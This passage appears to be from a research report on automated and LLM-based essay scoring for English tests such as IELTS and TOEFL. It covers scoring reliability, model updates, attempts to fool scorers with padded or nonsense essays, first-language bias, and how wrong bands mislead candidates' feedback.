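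More detailed instructions don't always improve scoring. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave five older open models either the full rubric or just the scale and the names of any separate criteria. The full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with human raters (QWK) from 0.53 to 0.60 on American school essays that received one overall score, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE, the collection of learners' essays with six separate scores. IELTS, with its four criteria, is more like ELLIPSE. The full rubric also changed how harshly some models scored. On the school essays, which are scored from 1 to 6, GPT-OSS 120B's scores were on average 1.47 points too low without it and 0.68 too low with it.

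Paraphrasing a rubric can change how harshly a model scores relative to other models. Sunkavalli ranked the models from harshest to most lenient under two versions of a rubric that meant the same thing. Roughly one pair of models in five changed places in English, and about one in twenty did in Portuguese.

The order of the material may also affect scores. Kucia and colleagues cite research which found that LLMs acting as judges are sensitive to where a text appears in the input. Developers often include scored essays as examples, so rearranging them might change a candidate's band, but none of these experiments tested that. The closest evidence is from Kay and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.1 Instant marked much more generously when earlier essays were in the same chat.

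### When the model changes

Pack, Barrett and Escalante (2024), in *Large language models and automated essay scoring of English language learner writing*, found that properly calibrated LLMs could give valid and reliable scores for several aspects of learners' writing, according to a summary in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025). But a calibration applies to one version of one model, and AI companies release new versions every few months.

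Sunkavalli measured what happened to the average score of the same 977 essays when a newer model replaced an older one from the same company:

| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts follow no pattern, so a developer can't predict the effect of an update from the previous one. Sonnet, for example, became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. The largest shift was 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human scores. If IELTS Writing bands have a standard deviation of about 1, as assumed earlier, that would be about three quarters of a band. Candidates who used a practice tool before and after such an update could easily mistake the lower scores for a decline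 in their English.

These were changes between named versions. Sunkavalli also re-scored 12 fixed essays at intervals to check whether companies had altered a model without changing its name, and found no such changes, although one model became unavailable partway through the study. However, a practice website can still switch to a different model without telling candidates.

### Les Perelman's nonsense essays

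Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and died in November 2025, was the best-known critic of how computer programs score essays. He first criticized human marking. In 2005 he examined essays from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and found that longer essays got higher scores and that factual errors did not lower scores. In 2012 he showed that ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, could give long, pretentious essays higher scores than well-written ones.

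Developers originally defended automated scoring by arguing that it closely reproduced human scores. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argued that matching human scores was not enough. A program that matches them by relying on length will still give longer essays higher scores when they are no better.

In 2014 Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL Generator, a program that produces grammatical but meaningless essays full of impressive vocabulary. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reports e-rater scores for 38 of them. The engine gave another essay zero for being off topic. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) concludes that scoring engines use measurable stand-ins for good writing, and that several engines would give a high score to any text with enough of these, however incoherent.

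ETS responded by developing a way to detect such essays. The patent *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023) describes training a program on nonsense essays and essays written in good faith to tell them apart. Perelman replied that this solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student could use the generator during an exam.

He had a point, because a detector for one generator's output doesn't enable the scoring engine to recognise meaning, and a candidate can still memorise impressive sentences that don't fit the question. But nonsense essays are an extreme test. They show what an engine may fail to detect, but don't measure how many real candidates gain from those failures. ETS also used human raters alongside e-rater on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school.

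Outsiders have had trouble investigating further. Perelman wrote that ETS would no longer give him access to e-rater unless he let the company review his publications and remove references to ETS. ETS disputed that this was censorship.

### Whether LLM scorers can be misled

Older tests of scoring programs found that repeating a passage could raise an essay's score. Newer neural networks didn't necessarily fix this. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites a study of one such system in which duplicating the whole response raised the score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6.

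Walsh and Ivan tried similar changes on a system in which GPT-5 models identify features of a response and a regression formula turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 short answers, averaging 54 words, and scored them again.

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added | 3.28 |

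Repetition now lowered the score, and padding with a restatement had almost no effect. The memorised sentence raised it slightly, although that sentence contained some relevant content. The system penalised off-topic answers heavily.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a company testing its own product, which measures skills such as teamwork rather than English. Its designers wanted it to ignore poor spelling, and random errors in up to 30% of the characters barely changed the average score. Ignoring such errors would be a serious fault in an English test. There is no sign that LLMs generally ignore language errors when told to assess them, since Kucia and colleagues found that the models often scored grammar more harshly than people did. Still, a developer who cites this robustness as evidence for an IELTS tool would need to repeat the test with IELTS essays.

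Fluent, polished writing may be more likely to mislead an LLM than crude padding. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam and then marked them. It gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and the other one 26 points. With the same marking instructions, it gave real students an average of 18.2, while human markers gave those students an average of 13.95.

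This looks like a model favouring its own style, but no human marked the 20 essays, so they may simply have been very good. The result still raises doubt about practice tools that rewrite a candidate's essay and then give the new version a higher band. If the same model rewrites and scores the essay, the increase is weak evidence that an examiner would also give it a higher band.

Crude padding is also less of a danger because LLM scores depend on length much less than human scores do. In Rangel and Davalos's experiment, the typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low.

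It isn't clear whether human raters give length too much weight or the models give it too little. A longer essay often contains a more developed argument, which the rubric rewards. Rangel and Davalos still found a correlation of 0.36 between model and human scores among essays of similar length, so the models do pick up other aspects of quality. The result suggests that padding an essay is unlikely to help candidates much with an LLM scorer, but a full and well-supported essay may get less credit than it deserves.

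### How e-rater scored essays written by AI

LLMs provide a more realistic test than Perelman's BABEL Generator, because they write fluent English on the topic. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) at ETS had ten LLMs each write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions, 2,000 in all. Professional GRE raters and e-rater both scored the essays from 0 to 6. The raters didn't know that AI had written any of them.

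| Model that wrote the essays | Average human score | Average e-rater score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave higher average scores than the human raters to essays from all ten models. The result for the original Llama is much more worrying than the 0.65 gap for GPT-4o, which has attracted the most attention. Human raters gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or lower, which on the GRE scale means seriously flawed or worse, while e-rater gave 79% of Llama's essays a 4 or higher. This is close to what Perelman had claimed, and it comes from ETS's own researchers.

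The engine's measurements help to explain the gap. Zhong and colleagues compared the AI essays with 200 that people wrote in 2021. E-rater detected about half as many errors in usage and mechanics (such as punctuation and capital letters) in GPT-4o's essays as in the human ones. GPT-4o's essays also had more parts, around 12 compared with 8, but the parts were shorter, at about 44 words compared with 73. The human raters apparently noticed the thin content, while e-rater scored the essays higher for having few errors.

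Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, defends e-rater, arguing that the problem is an assumption that no longer holds rather than a flaw in the engine. ETS trained it on human essays, and people who write accurately and organise their work well usually reason well too. AI can produce polished prose with little thought behind it, which breaks that connection. Hao says the problem mainly affects unsupervised writing, since a supervised test can keep AI tools out. The paper recommends better screening for AI text and more weight on reasoning and evidence.

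This defence is reasonable for an ordinary candidate in a supervised exam. But anyone who makes it also concedes Perelman's main point, that the engine scores signs of good writing and relies on those signs usually accompanying good writing. Supervision doesn't fully protect that connection, because candidates can memorise polished sentences before the exam, and coaching schools have an obvious reason to supply them.

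### The dispute over TOEFL scoring

The question became more urgent in January 2026, when ETS introduced a TOEFL in which an AI engine routinely scores the two continuous writing tasks. The following month IELTS published *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, in which Ren and Blackhurst (2026) argue that the new test measures a narrower construct than the old one because of both its tasks and its scoring.

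In one task of the old test, candidates read a text, listened to a lecture and summarised how the two were related. The new test has dropped this task, although Ren and Blackhurst consider this kind of writing from sources perhaps the most important for university study. They also think the time limits for the email and the discussion post leave little chance to plan or revise. Short texts are harder for a machine to score because measures such as vocabulary range are less stable when there are fewer words.

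On scoring, they compare the rubric with the features that ETS says the engine uses. ETS's technical manual lists these examples for the email task:

| What the rubric asks for | Features the engine measures |
|---|---|
| Elaboration that supports the purpose of the email | Number of sentences, coherence, similarity to the question |
| Varied sentences and idiomatic word choice | Sentence variety, word frequency, correct word combinations |
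| Politeness, register and organisation | Politeness indicators, such as modal verbs and hedging words |
| Almost no errors | Errors in grammar, word use, spelling and punctuation |

Ren and Blackhurst object most strongly to the first row. A longer but only loosely relevant email, or one with many stock linking phrases, could score well on these features without achieving its purpose. They make a similar criticism of the discussion task, where the rubric requires relevant and well-elaborated explanations but the published features don't directly measure the quality of an explanation.

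ETS argues from a different idea of what the test is for. Manna and colleagues describe the construct as a combination of communication tasks and selected basic skills, which ETS chose because they predict overall proficiency quickly and reliably. They don't claim that the test covers every kind of academic writing. The engine learns from human scores how much each feature should count, and human raters take over when it has difficulty scoring a response. When ETS tested the engine on 1,914 writing responses that two people had scored, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of the two human scores, while the two human scores correlated at 0.85 with each other.

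Those figures make the engine look level with a human rater because they compare it with an average of two scores, which favours the machine, as explained earlier. Uto's method allows a fairer comparison. If one rater's reliability is 0.85, the reliability of the average is 2 × 0.85 ÷ 1.85, or 0.92. A machine exactly as accurate as one rater would then reach a correlation of √(0.85 × 0.92), or 0.88. On the usual assumptions, the engine is therefore slightly less accurate than a single human rater. It still does well, and much better than most of the practice tools described above.

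The objection about the construct still applies even when the correlation is high. ETS published the figure before the new test began, so it can't reflect the writing of people who have prepared for this version and its engine. If coaching schools start to teach students to raise the measured features, the engine's agreement with human raters could fall.

The critics' evidence has limits too. IELTS competes with TOEFL for the same candidates and uses human marking as a selling point, so it benefits if universities distrust machine scores. Ren and Blackhurst had no access to the engine and didn't test any responses on it. They worked from tables of examples, which give neither the full list of features nor their weights. For example, "similarity to question prompt" could mean a simple count of shared words or a more sophisticated comparison of meaning. They do credit ETS for publishing some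 of the features.

The argument about the tasks is stronger, because the new test clearly no longer requires candidates to write from sources. A university that needs to know whether applicants can do this cannot learn it from the Writing score, whether humans or an engine do the marking. The argument about the engine is plausible, particularly after the e-rater results, but unproven. ETS could test it by having the engine and human raters score fluent responses that do not fulfil the task, and publishing the difference.

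## Whether writers from different backgrounds are scored alike

A program can score consistently and resist padding, yet still be unfair to some groups of writers. In English tests, the main worry is the candidate's first language (L1). It affects the errors people make in English and how they organise an argument, and computers can often identify it from the text alone. A scoring program may therefore respond to signs of a writer's background even when that background isn't part of its input. This concern predates LLMs. In 2012, for example, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human and machine essay scores by gender, ethnicity and country.

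### Equal scores for equally good essays

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) defines a fair test as one in which differences in scores come only from differences in the skill the test is meant to measure (the construct). For a scoring program, this means that equally good essays should get the same score on average, whoever wrote them. Group averages can still differ, because some groups of candidates write better English than others.

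TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, shows how much scores can differ between language groups. It contains 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters placed 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the highest of three bands, but only 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'. A program that gave both groups the same average score would have to underrate the German speakers or overrate the Japanese speakers.

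Score compression also makes it misleading to compare the average machine score with the average human score within each group. Loukina and colleagues at ETS showed this with human scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, for spoken answers by speakers of six languages. They added random noise to the scores and fitted a formula to predict the original scores from the noisy ones. The formula had no information about first language, and its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.83. Even so, the German speakers' average was 3.16 in the predictions and 3.35 in the human scores, while the Japanese speakers' predicted average was too high.

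The compression formula given earlier predicts almost exactly this result. With a correlation of 0.83, R² is 0.69, so a group's average machine score should be 69% as far from the overall average of 2.76 as its average human score is. For the German speakers, that gives 2.76 + 0.69 × (3.35 − 2.76), or 3.17. They lose marks because more of them are strong writers, not because they speak German. When the researchers compared groups with the same mix of human scores, the differences almost disappeared.

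A very unfair program can also pass this check. If it gave every German speaker 3.35 and every Japanese speaker 2.29, its average error would be zero in both groups, even though it ignored what the candidates said. Loukina and colleagues built a similar program that used only a candidate's home country and the country where they took the test, and its average error hardly differed between groups.

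A useful test has to compare writers of equal ability. Researchers usually approximate this by comparing essays that human raters gave the same score.

### Gayed's study of 11 first languages

John Gayed of Waseda University made this comparison in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, published in July 2026. The study used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model mentioned earlier, which was fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays about two questions. Gayed used it to score all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, which answer eight other questions.

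The model gave scores in half points on a scale from 0 to 5. TOEFL11 doesn't include the exact human scores, only whether they were low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4.0 to 5.0), so Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands. The model chose the right band for 77.8% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.702. Calling every essay medium would have been right for 54.3%. The model was right for 57.6% of the low essays, 84.9% of the medium ones and 73.0% of the high ones, which fits the usual compression of scores toward the middle.

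Accuracy was similar for all eight questions, between 76.8% and 80.5%. This is encouraging, since the RoBERTa models that Qiu and colleagues tested did much worse when applied to a different IELTS collection. The model was off by two bands on only two essays, both of which it rated high and human raters rated low. Both texts break off mid-sentence, so the errors may come from the data.

The results by first language are less encouraging. The offset in the last column shows how many standard deviations the model's scores for a group are from its average score for all essays given the same band by human raters.

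| First language | Rated high by humans | Medium essays correct | High essays correct | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
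| Chinese | 25.0% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |

The model looks most accurate for Japanese speakers in the medium band and least accurate for them in the high band. Both results occur because the model scores Japanese speakers' essays somewhat lower than other essays that human raters put in the same band. This rarely moves a medium essay out of its band, but it moves almost half of the high essays down to medium. This pattern doesn't show in overall accuracy, which is 79.1% for Japanese speakers and 76.5% for German speakers.

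Gayed also compared speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) with speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the five-point scale, the European group scored higher by 0.21 points within the low band, 0.33 within the medium band and 0.30 within the high band.

### How much of the gap is bias

Gayed offers two explanations and says both may be partly right. The model may be reacting to features that come from the writer's first language and have little to do with the quality of the writing. Or the European group's essays may really be better within each band, which is possible because a band covers three different scores. A medium essay could have a human score of 2.5 or 3.5, and TOEFL11 doesn't include the exact score.

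The table partly supports the second explanation. Groups with a larger share of high essays tend to have higher offsets, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.96. Hindi speakers, who are in neither regional group, have one of the largest positive offsets, while Italian speakers have almost none. The strength of a group's writing therefore seems to matter more than its language's region. Medium essays from a strong group are more likely to be near the top of the band.

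We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the human scores for each language follow a bell curve. We can then calculate the average human score within each band from the shares of low, medium and high essays.

| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Gap expected from real differences within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 |

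Errors by the human raters would widen the expected gap slightly. When a writer from a strong group gets a low score, the rater is more likely to have been too harsh than when a writer from a weak group gets the same score. On the usual assumptions,

average true score = group average + reliability × (human score − group average)

If the human scores in TOEFL11 have a reliability of 0.9, this adds about 0.05 points to the expected gap in each band, leaving between 0.1 and 0.2 points unexplained. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the model treats the groups differently, and that this accounts for perhaps a third to two thirds of the gap Gayed measured. The original human scores, or a second rating of some of the essays, would give a firmer answer.

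Gayed also checked whether the offset depended on how many training essays each group had written, and found no sign that it did. Korean speakers had written 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers 52, yet their offsets were in opposite directions. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and still had a negative offset. The check did not cover the scores those essays had received, which may matter more than their number.

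### Evidence from other scoring systems

An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found a similar result for German speakers. According to Gayed, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL11 essays and tested it on 880 others, divided equally between speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model scored all four groups higher than the human raters did, with the largest gap for German speakers (a standardised mean difference of +0.29). Compression alone would have lowered the German speakers' average, so this suggests a real offset. But the test included only four low-band essays by German speakers. Both studies also used TOEFL11, so if its human scores are too low for German speakers, both would show the same false bias.

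Loukina and colleagues tested a speech scoring program that used 77 features of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary. Among answers with the same human score, the program scored German speakers 0.16 points higher than Spanish speakers on a scale from 1 to 4. It scored Chinese speakers 0.10 points lower than Spanish speakers, Korean speakers 0.11 lower and Japanese speakers 0.33 lower.

Most of this could come from errors in the human scores. Two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.66. With that reliability, the formula above predicts that even a program that gave everyone their true score would give German speakers 0.15 more than Spanish speakers, Chinese speakers 0.11 less, Korean speakers 0.10 less and Japanese speakers 0.21 less. Only the difference for Japanese speakers is clearly larger than predicted. The reliability of the human scores therefore matters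 when deciding whether a difference between groups with the same human score is bias.

The offsets may differ in other systems, and neither Gayed's model nor this speech program is an IELTS practice tool. Candidates would need similar figures for the program that scores their own essays, and these can be hard to find even for an official test. LanguageCert, for instance, has left comparing groups to the third phase of its validation programme.

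### What a small offset does at a cut score

Suppose a program scores one group 0.15 bands too high and another 0.15 too low, a total gap of 0.3. As in earlier examples, its other errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, it rounds to the nearest half band, and the cut score is 7.0.

| True level | Pass rate with no offset | Pass rate if scored 0.15 too high | Pass rate if scored 0.15 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
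| 7.0 | 69% | 79% | 58% |
| 6.5 | 31% | 42% | 21% |

Among candidates who write exactly at the required level of 7.0, 79% of the favoured group pass, compared with 58% of the other group. Candidates who are half a band short are twice as likely to pass if they are from the favoured group. If only half of the gap were bias, the pass rates at 7.0 would still be 74% and 64%.

In TOEFL11, if a university had required a high band, Gayed's model would have rejected 48.4% of the Japanese speakers and 14.4% of the German speakers whose essays human raters had placed in that band. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the Japanese speakers' essays were probably closer to the band's lower boundary.

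### Human raters differ by background too

All these comparisons treat the human score as the standard, but raters' backgrounds can affect how they mark. In *Genre and Rater Variation in IELTS Writing Assessment* (Shoghi, Bahrami and Mahshanian, 2025), 11 English-speaking and 11 Persian-speaking teachers marked essays by advanced Iranian learners. The teachers had assessed IELTS writing before and used the public IELTS band descriptors, but they were not marking the official test.

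| Essay type and criterion | English-speaking raters | Persian-speaking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative, content | 6.49 | 7.22 |
| Argumentative, grammar | 8.36 | 7.23 |
| Descriptive, content | 6.64 | 7.82 |
| Descriptive, grammar | 8.18 | 7.27 |

The Persian-speaking raters were about a mark stricter on grammar and more generous on content. In an IELTS Writing band, these differences would be small and partly cancel out, but a candidate with good ideas and weak grammar could still do better with one group of raters than the other.

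The study's figures for organisation contradict each other, and its abstract mentions 150 essays although the method describes 15 learners writing two each. Because all the writers were Iranian, it can't show whether raters favour people who share their first language. Still, it shows that using human raters instead of a program wouldn't remove the effect of background from the scores. IELTS reduces the influence of any one person by using several examiners for each Writing result.

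### Whether machines inherit, reduce or add bias

A scoring program can learn a tendency that its raters share, and comparing its scores with those same raters' scores won't reveal it. For example, a program trained only on scores from the Persian-speaking raters in the study by Shoghi and colleagues would probably score grammar strictly.

Training can also reduce bias. If many raters scored the training essays, their individual preferences partly cancel out. The same model then scores every candidate, so the result no longer depends on which rater marks the essay.

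But a program can also add bias that wasn't in the human scores, because it gives all essays with the same measured features the same average score. Suppose many training essays by Japanese speakers leave out "a" and "the", and most of those essays received 5.5, largely because their arguments were also weak. A program that measures argument quality poorly will learn to connect missing articles with a score near 5.5. A Japanese speaker who leaves out articles but argues very well will then get too low a score, even if every human score in the training set was fair.

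This kind of bias would favour strong groups and penalise weak ones, which is the pattern in Gayed's results. It would also explain why the number of training essays from each group made no clear difference, since the program learns from the essays' scores.

In the speech experiment, Loukina and colleagues removed 43 of the 77 features because their values differed too much between speakers of different languages who had the same human score. This reduced the share of the program's error related to first language, among answers with the same human score, from 6.2% to 3.0%, but it also lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.71 to 0.67. Training a separate formula for each language raised the share to 13.5%, because each formula pulled its speakers' scores towards the average for their own group.

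An LLM that scores essays from instructions alone has not learned from a particular set of raters, but it may still weigh the criteria differently from people. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, presented in April 2026, compared the LLM Qwen with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high school pupils. The overall scores were similar, but Qwen put more weight on accurate grammar, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences. The human raters tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and visual presentation. A group of writers with good content and many small errors would therefore do worse with Qwen than with human raters, even if the model took no account of their first language.

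### The Gothenburg dissertation

*Fairness in the Age of Automation*, Muñoz Sánchez's 2026 dissertation at the University of Gothenburg, looks for bias in models that assign learners' essays to levels of the Common European Framework. Most of the essays are in Swedish, with some in English and French. The dissertation examines which features of learners' language the models pick up and whether names in an essay affect the result.

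In an earlier test of whether names influence human assessors, Emilia Aldrin asked 113 of them to mark the same Swedish text with a traditional Swedish, an ethnically marked or an Anglo-American name inserted in it. The name seemed to have some influence on the marks for language, but the differences were not statistically significant.

*Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score* (Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers in the dissertation, reports a similar test on machines. The researchers replaced the single personal name in each of seven essays with 80 Swedish, Finnish, Anglo-American and Arabic names in turn. They ran the resulting 560 versions through a Swedish BERT model and an older program based on measured features. Changing the name never altered the level that either program assigned.

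This is good news, particularly for BERT, which the researchers had expected to show some bias. But the programs could only assign one of six broad levels, so the experiment would miss any effect too small to move an essay across a boundary. None of the seven essays was at C1 or C2, the two highest levels. The experiment also changed only the name, so it can't show how the programs score the errors and sentence patterns that come from a writer's first language.

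Low accuracy was a bigger problem than the effect of names. BERT assigned the right level to only 66% of the ordinary test essays, and the older program did so for 25%. Muñoz Sánchez concludes that the systems appear to rely on relevant features of learners' language, but perform far too poorly for any high-stakes use.

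## What happens when feedback rests on a wrong score

A wrong band from a practice tool does harm only when somebody acts on it. Candidates revise their writing using the advice that comes with the band, and they use the band itself to decide when to book the test. An error in the band affects both the revision and the booking decision, but not equally.

### How an error travels through the feedback

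A typical tool estimates a band, picks the criterion with the lowest score and gives advice on it. The candidate revises the essay, and the tool scores the new version. *IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback*, for example, describes a platform that shows candidates a predicted band with strong points, weak points and suggestions, and lets them submit an essay up to three times.

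This platform's DistilBERT model gave one in four of its test essays a score more than a band away from the human score.

A tool can misidentify a candidate's weakest criterion when its scoring errors differ between criteria. If it scores all four criteria one band too low, the weakest is still the weakest. But suppose a candidate's grammar is one band below the other three criteria, and the tool's errors on the four criteria are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.75 of a band. The tool will then pick grammar about 65% of the time. Otherwise, the candidate will work on something that was not the main problem. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the share of correct picks to 82%. If an LLM repeats one overall judgement under four headings, as some seem to do, its choice of the weakest criterion is close to arbitrary.

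The second score can hide the mistake. When the tool scores the revision,

observed gain = real gain + (error in second score − error in first score)

If a tool scores both the original and the revised essay half a band too low, the errors cancel and the gain is correct. They don't cancel when the tool recommends a change that it rewards and examiners do not. A tool that overvalues long words may recommend longer words and then give the revised essay a higher band for having them. The candidate sees the score rise and has good reason to trust the advice.

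### Two invented candidates

Lena and Omar are hypothetical, and the prices are invented round figures. Lena writes at band 7.5 and needs 7.0 to register as a doctor. A practice tool gives her essay 6.5 and lists some small language errors. She corrects them, which is sensible, but the new version gets 6.6, which the tool displays as 6.5. She decides she isn't ready, waits two months and pays for eight lessons at £30 each.

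If Lena had taken the test straight away, she would have had about a 95% or higher chance of getting at least 7.0, even with the larger of the two standard errors estimated earlier for IELTS Writing. She eventually takes the test, gets 7.5 and credits the lessons. She has lost the £240 and the two months, and she never finds out that the estimate was wrong.

Omar writes at 6.0 and needs 6.5 for a university place. The tool gives him 7.0, half a band more than he needs. Its feedback praises his clear position and suggests more varied vocabulary, but an examiner would have told him that his main ideas lack support. He pays £200 for the test with only a 19% to 29% chance of reaching 6.5 in Writing. He gets 6.0, pays for a retake and may miss the application deadline.

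Omar at least learns that the tool was wrong, so providers that rely on complaints will probably hear more from people like him than from people like Lena.

### An experiment with simulated candidates

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske tested the feedback loop on 30 Task 2 essays from a Hugging Face collection. DistilBERT scored each essay, and the platform produced advice based partly on that score. Five types of simulated candidate then revised six essays each according to set rules, and DistilBERT scored the revised essays.

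| Type of reviser | Main changes | Average change (bands) | Essays with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | Grammar, spelling, punctuation | +0.083 | 6 of 6 |
| Structural | Paragraph breaks, topic sentences | +0.046 | 4 of 6 |
| Selective | Only one or two suggestions | +0.071 | 4 of 6 |
| Coherence | Flow, connecting words | −0.053 | 3 of 6 |
| Conservative | Safe edits, no rewritten sentences | +0.154 | 6 of 6 |

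The average score rose by 0.060 bands, from 6.724 to 6.784. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.011), so chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Seven of the 30 essays (23.3%) scored lower after revision.

The paper calls this a medium effect because Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation, was 0.504. But that calculation used the standard deviation of the changes, which was only about 0.12 of a band. Dividing the average gain of 0.06 by the standard deviation of the essays' original scores (0.49) gives a d of 0.12, which is very small. On a tool that rounds to half bands, that gain would raise the displayed band for roughly one essay in eight.

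The experiment cannot show that anyone learned to write better, because no real candidates took part and nobody wrote a new essay afterwards. It also doesn't show that the revised essays were better, because the same model helped choose the advice and then scored the revisions. The rise in scores may mean only that the advice suited that model's scoring.

The gain is also about a tenth of the model's mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.666. A small rise in the model's score can still be real, because an error that affects both versions of an essay cancels out, but we can't tell whether an examiner would have noticed any improvement. That MAE also comes from a different collection of essays. Encoders trained on the Kaggle essays have done much worse on Hugging Face essays, so the model's error on these 30 may have been larger.

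A fairer test would have included a group that revised without advice, since rereading an essay and correcting its spelling can help on its own. The advice came from the rules in the platform's first two versions, which had predicted human scores no better than giving every essay the same score would.

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske's results are too weak to support their conclusion that conservative corrections are more reliable than work on coherence. The average change of −0.053 comes from only six essays and is about one standard error below zero, so it could easily be chance. The model also cuts off each essay after 256 tokens, so it would miss most improvements to the last paragraphs. A candidate who followed the paper's conclusion might neglect coherence, which counts for a quarter of the mark, because one model is bad at measuring it.

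They do acknowledge that the platform needs trials with real candidates and validation by examiners. *FeedEval* (2026) uses a similar loop to compare good and bad comments. Small LLMs stand in for the students, and a trained scoring model measures their revisions. *FeedEval* also has human experts compare the comments directly, and it accepts that tests with real students are ultimately necessary.

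### Free chatbots and official IELTS answers

Many candidates paste their essays into a chatbot instead of using specialised tools. Sangia (2026), in *Low-Resource Strategies for IELTS Writing Preparation using Free Generative AI*, tested four free chatbots on 110 sample Academic Writing answers, covering both tasks, from official IELTS books and the IELTS website. Each chatbot received the question and the answer, but not the band descriptors, and had to give one exact band.

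| Chatbot | Average difference from official band | Exact | Within half a band | Within one band | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.92 | 15.5% | 40.9% | 72.7% | 0.51 |
| Claude | −0.37 | 30.9% | 64.5% | 84.5% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | −0.17 | 32.7% | 73.6% | 94.5% | 0.75 |
| Gemini | −0.05 | 27.3% | 62.7% | 93.6% | 0.62 |

The concordance coefficient in the last column has the same formula as the short version of quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) given earlier, so readers can interpret it the same way.

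ChatGPT scored 90 of the 110 answers too low and only three too high. It gave a 3.0 to an answer with an official band of 6.0. A candidate like Lena would quite likely get a discouraging score from it. Gemini's average was almost exactly right, but only because 45 scores that were too low and 35 that were too high nearly cancelled out. It gave a 6.0 to an answer with an official band of 3.5.

These results are better than those of most IELTS practice tools described earlier, but they may be too favourable. Official sample answers circulate widely with their bands, so the chatbots' training data may include some of them. The figures for Claude are also inconsistent, because Sangia reports that Claude scored 33 answers more than a band too low, but if 84.5% were within one band, only 17 could have been more than a band off in either direction. All four chatbots date from 2024, so a candidate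 using a current model could get quite different scores.

Two coders also rated the chatbots' comments for structure, depth, specificity and tone. All four chatbots organised their comments by the IELTS criteria and paired strengths with weaknesses. The suggestions were often practical, such as adding an overview sentence in Task 1 or stating a clear position in Task 2. But the wording was often imprecise, and some of the praise was superficial. No learners tried to use the comments.

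Sangia recommends DeepSeek and Gemini for rough band scores, and ChatGPT mainly for its comments. This advice makes sense only if a chatbot can give good comments even when its scores are poor.

### Whether the comments depend on the score

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, examined the connection between scores and feedback in 5,269 essays by American pupils and by university students learning English. Six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored the essays and explained their scores. A separate program then counted praise and criticism in the explanations.

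The models generally gave more praise and less criticism to essays they scored higher. For the learners' essays, criticism almost disappeared at the highest scores. The pattern was weaker for some features of the pupils' essays, including word choice and sentence fluency.

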